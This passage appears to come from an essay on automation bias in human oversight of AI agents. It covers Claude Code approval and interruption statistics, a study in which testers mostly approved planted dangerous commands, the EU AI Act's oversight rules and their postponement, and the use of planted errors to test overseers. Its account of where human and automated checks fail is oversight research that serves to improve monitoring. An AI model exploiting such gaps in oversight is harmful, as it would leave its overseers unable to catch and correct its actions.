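The figures for automatic approval compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to people who had reached 750. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving every step, they watch it work and step in when something goes wrong.

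That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. People have more to interrupt when an agent doesn't stop for approval. They most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

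The drop in human involvement on harder work is more worrying. In agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops are useful, but they have the same weakness as sending people only the cases where an AI is unsure, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask.

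Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request caused no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Selection could explain part of it, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

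Testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command if the automated check had missed it. They refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The invented example may have been optimistic, because even its weakened person caught a fifth of the critic's misses.

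Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces human approval, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to protect. Real users may be more careful, but they approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, but approving nearly all of them gives users little practice at refusing.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may often reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found an error. But the difference suggests that people still exercise some judgement, and use it more when a decision is large enough to think about.

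### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, companies must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand a system's capacities and limits and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

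This requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI that forms part of products covered by certain EU product laws apply from 2 August 2028.

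Knowing about automation bias probably isn't enough to prevent it. Workers in Jain and colleagues' study read repeated warnings about the assistant and still followed its wrong verdicts. In Skitka's study, explaining the errors to people helped only partly.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects other causes of automation bias, such as a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a court employee with four minutes per case may know about automation bias but have no time to check the system's output.

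The July amendments also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The weaker duty is less likely to lead employers to measure whether their staff can judge AI output.

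### Keeping overseers in practice

Overseers could do some of the work without AI, but the evidence that this would help is indirect. Practice seems to have helped the workers in Jain and colleagues' study and the people in Churina and colleagues' study who searched for evidence themselves. Pilots got worse at keeping track of a flight when they stopped flying. No trial has tested how much unaided practice an AI overseer needs.

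Reviewing some cases without the assistant could take little extra time. In the court study, students without it took about 13 seconds longer on each of seven requirements, or about 90 seconds per case. If court staff slowed down by the same amount, reviewing one case in 20 alone would add about 37 hours a year across 30,000 cases. Staff could then look at the assistant's recommendations before making a final decision, which would take slightly longer but protect the people in those cases from avoidable mistakes. It would also give staff feedback on their own judgement, although some of that feedback would be wrong.

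Another way to measure oversight is to plant known errors in the real work and count how many of them people catch. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can reveal a weakness not visible in ordinary approval rates. A 97% approval rate could come from careful people who see mostly safe commands or from people who approve everything, and researchers can distinguish the two only by including requests that people should refuse.

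Twenty planted errors would be enough to detect a large decline in one person. Someone who still catches half of such errors would catch four or fewer out of 20 less than 1% of the time. Detecting smaller changes, or a decline in a skill that was weak to begin with, would take many more planted errors or results from a whole team.

An organisation that plants errors to test its overseers would do better to use ones that its AI critic has missed, as the researchers did when they tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs. If it plants errors that the critic would catch anyway, it measures the part of the job that people can most safely neglect. In Anthropic's test, people's refusal rate was about three times as high for commands that the automated check blocked as for those it missed. Some of the errors should also be of kinds that overseers haven't practised on, since the pilots who had trained on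 puzzling instrument readings did no better with new ones.

Planted errors measure how alert people are and might also make them more alert, but none of these experiments tested whether they do. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail on purpose. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling people in advance that some items are tests and revealing each test straight after the person decides, before anyone acts on the decision. People would also find out quickly whether they were right, which rarely happens in ordinary oversight.

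Asking people for fewer decisions may help as well. Anthropic now leaves most routine approvals to its automated check by default, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This makes sense if people are poor at judging the 50th command but willing to think about a plan. However, they may have seen very few dangerous commands by the time the automated check misses one, which makes practice and testing more important.

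Jain and colleagues suggest a more ambitious solution, an assistant designed to teach overseers as well as help them. It might show the evidence first and give its verdict only after the overseer has made a judgement. The chess experiment offers some support for that order, but the chess players had a nearly perfect engine to correct them. An overseer's assistant would sometimes teach its mistakes, and if the system under review made the same ones, the overseer would learn to approve them.
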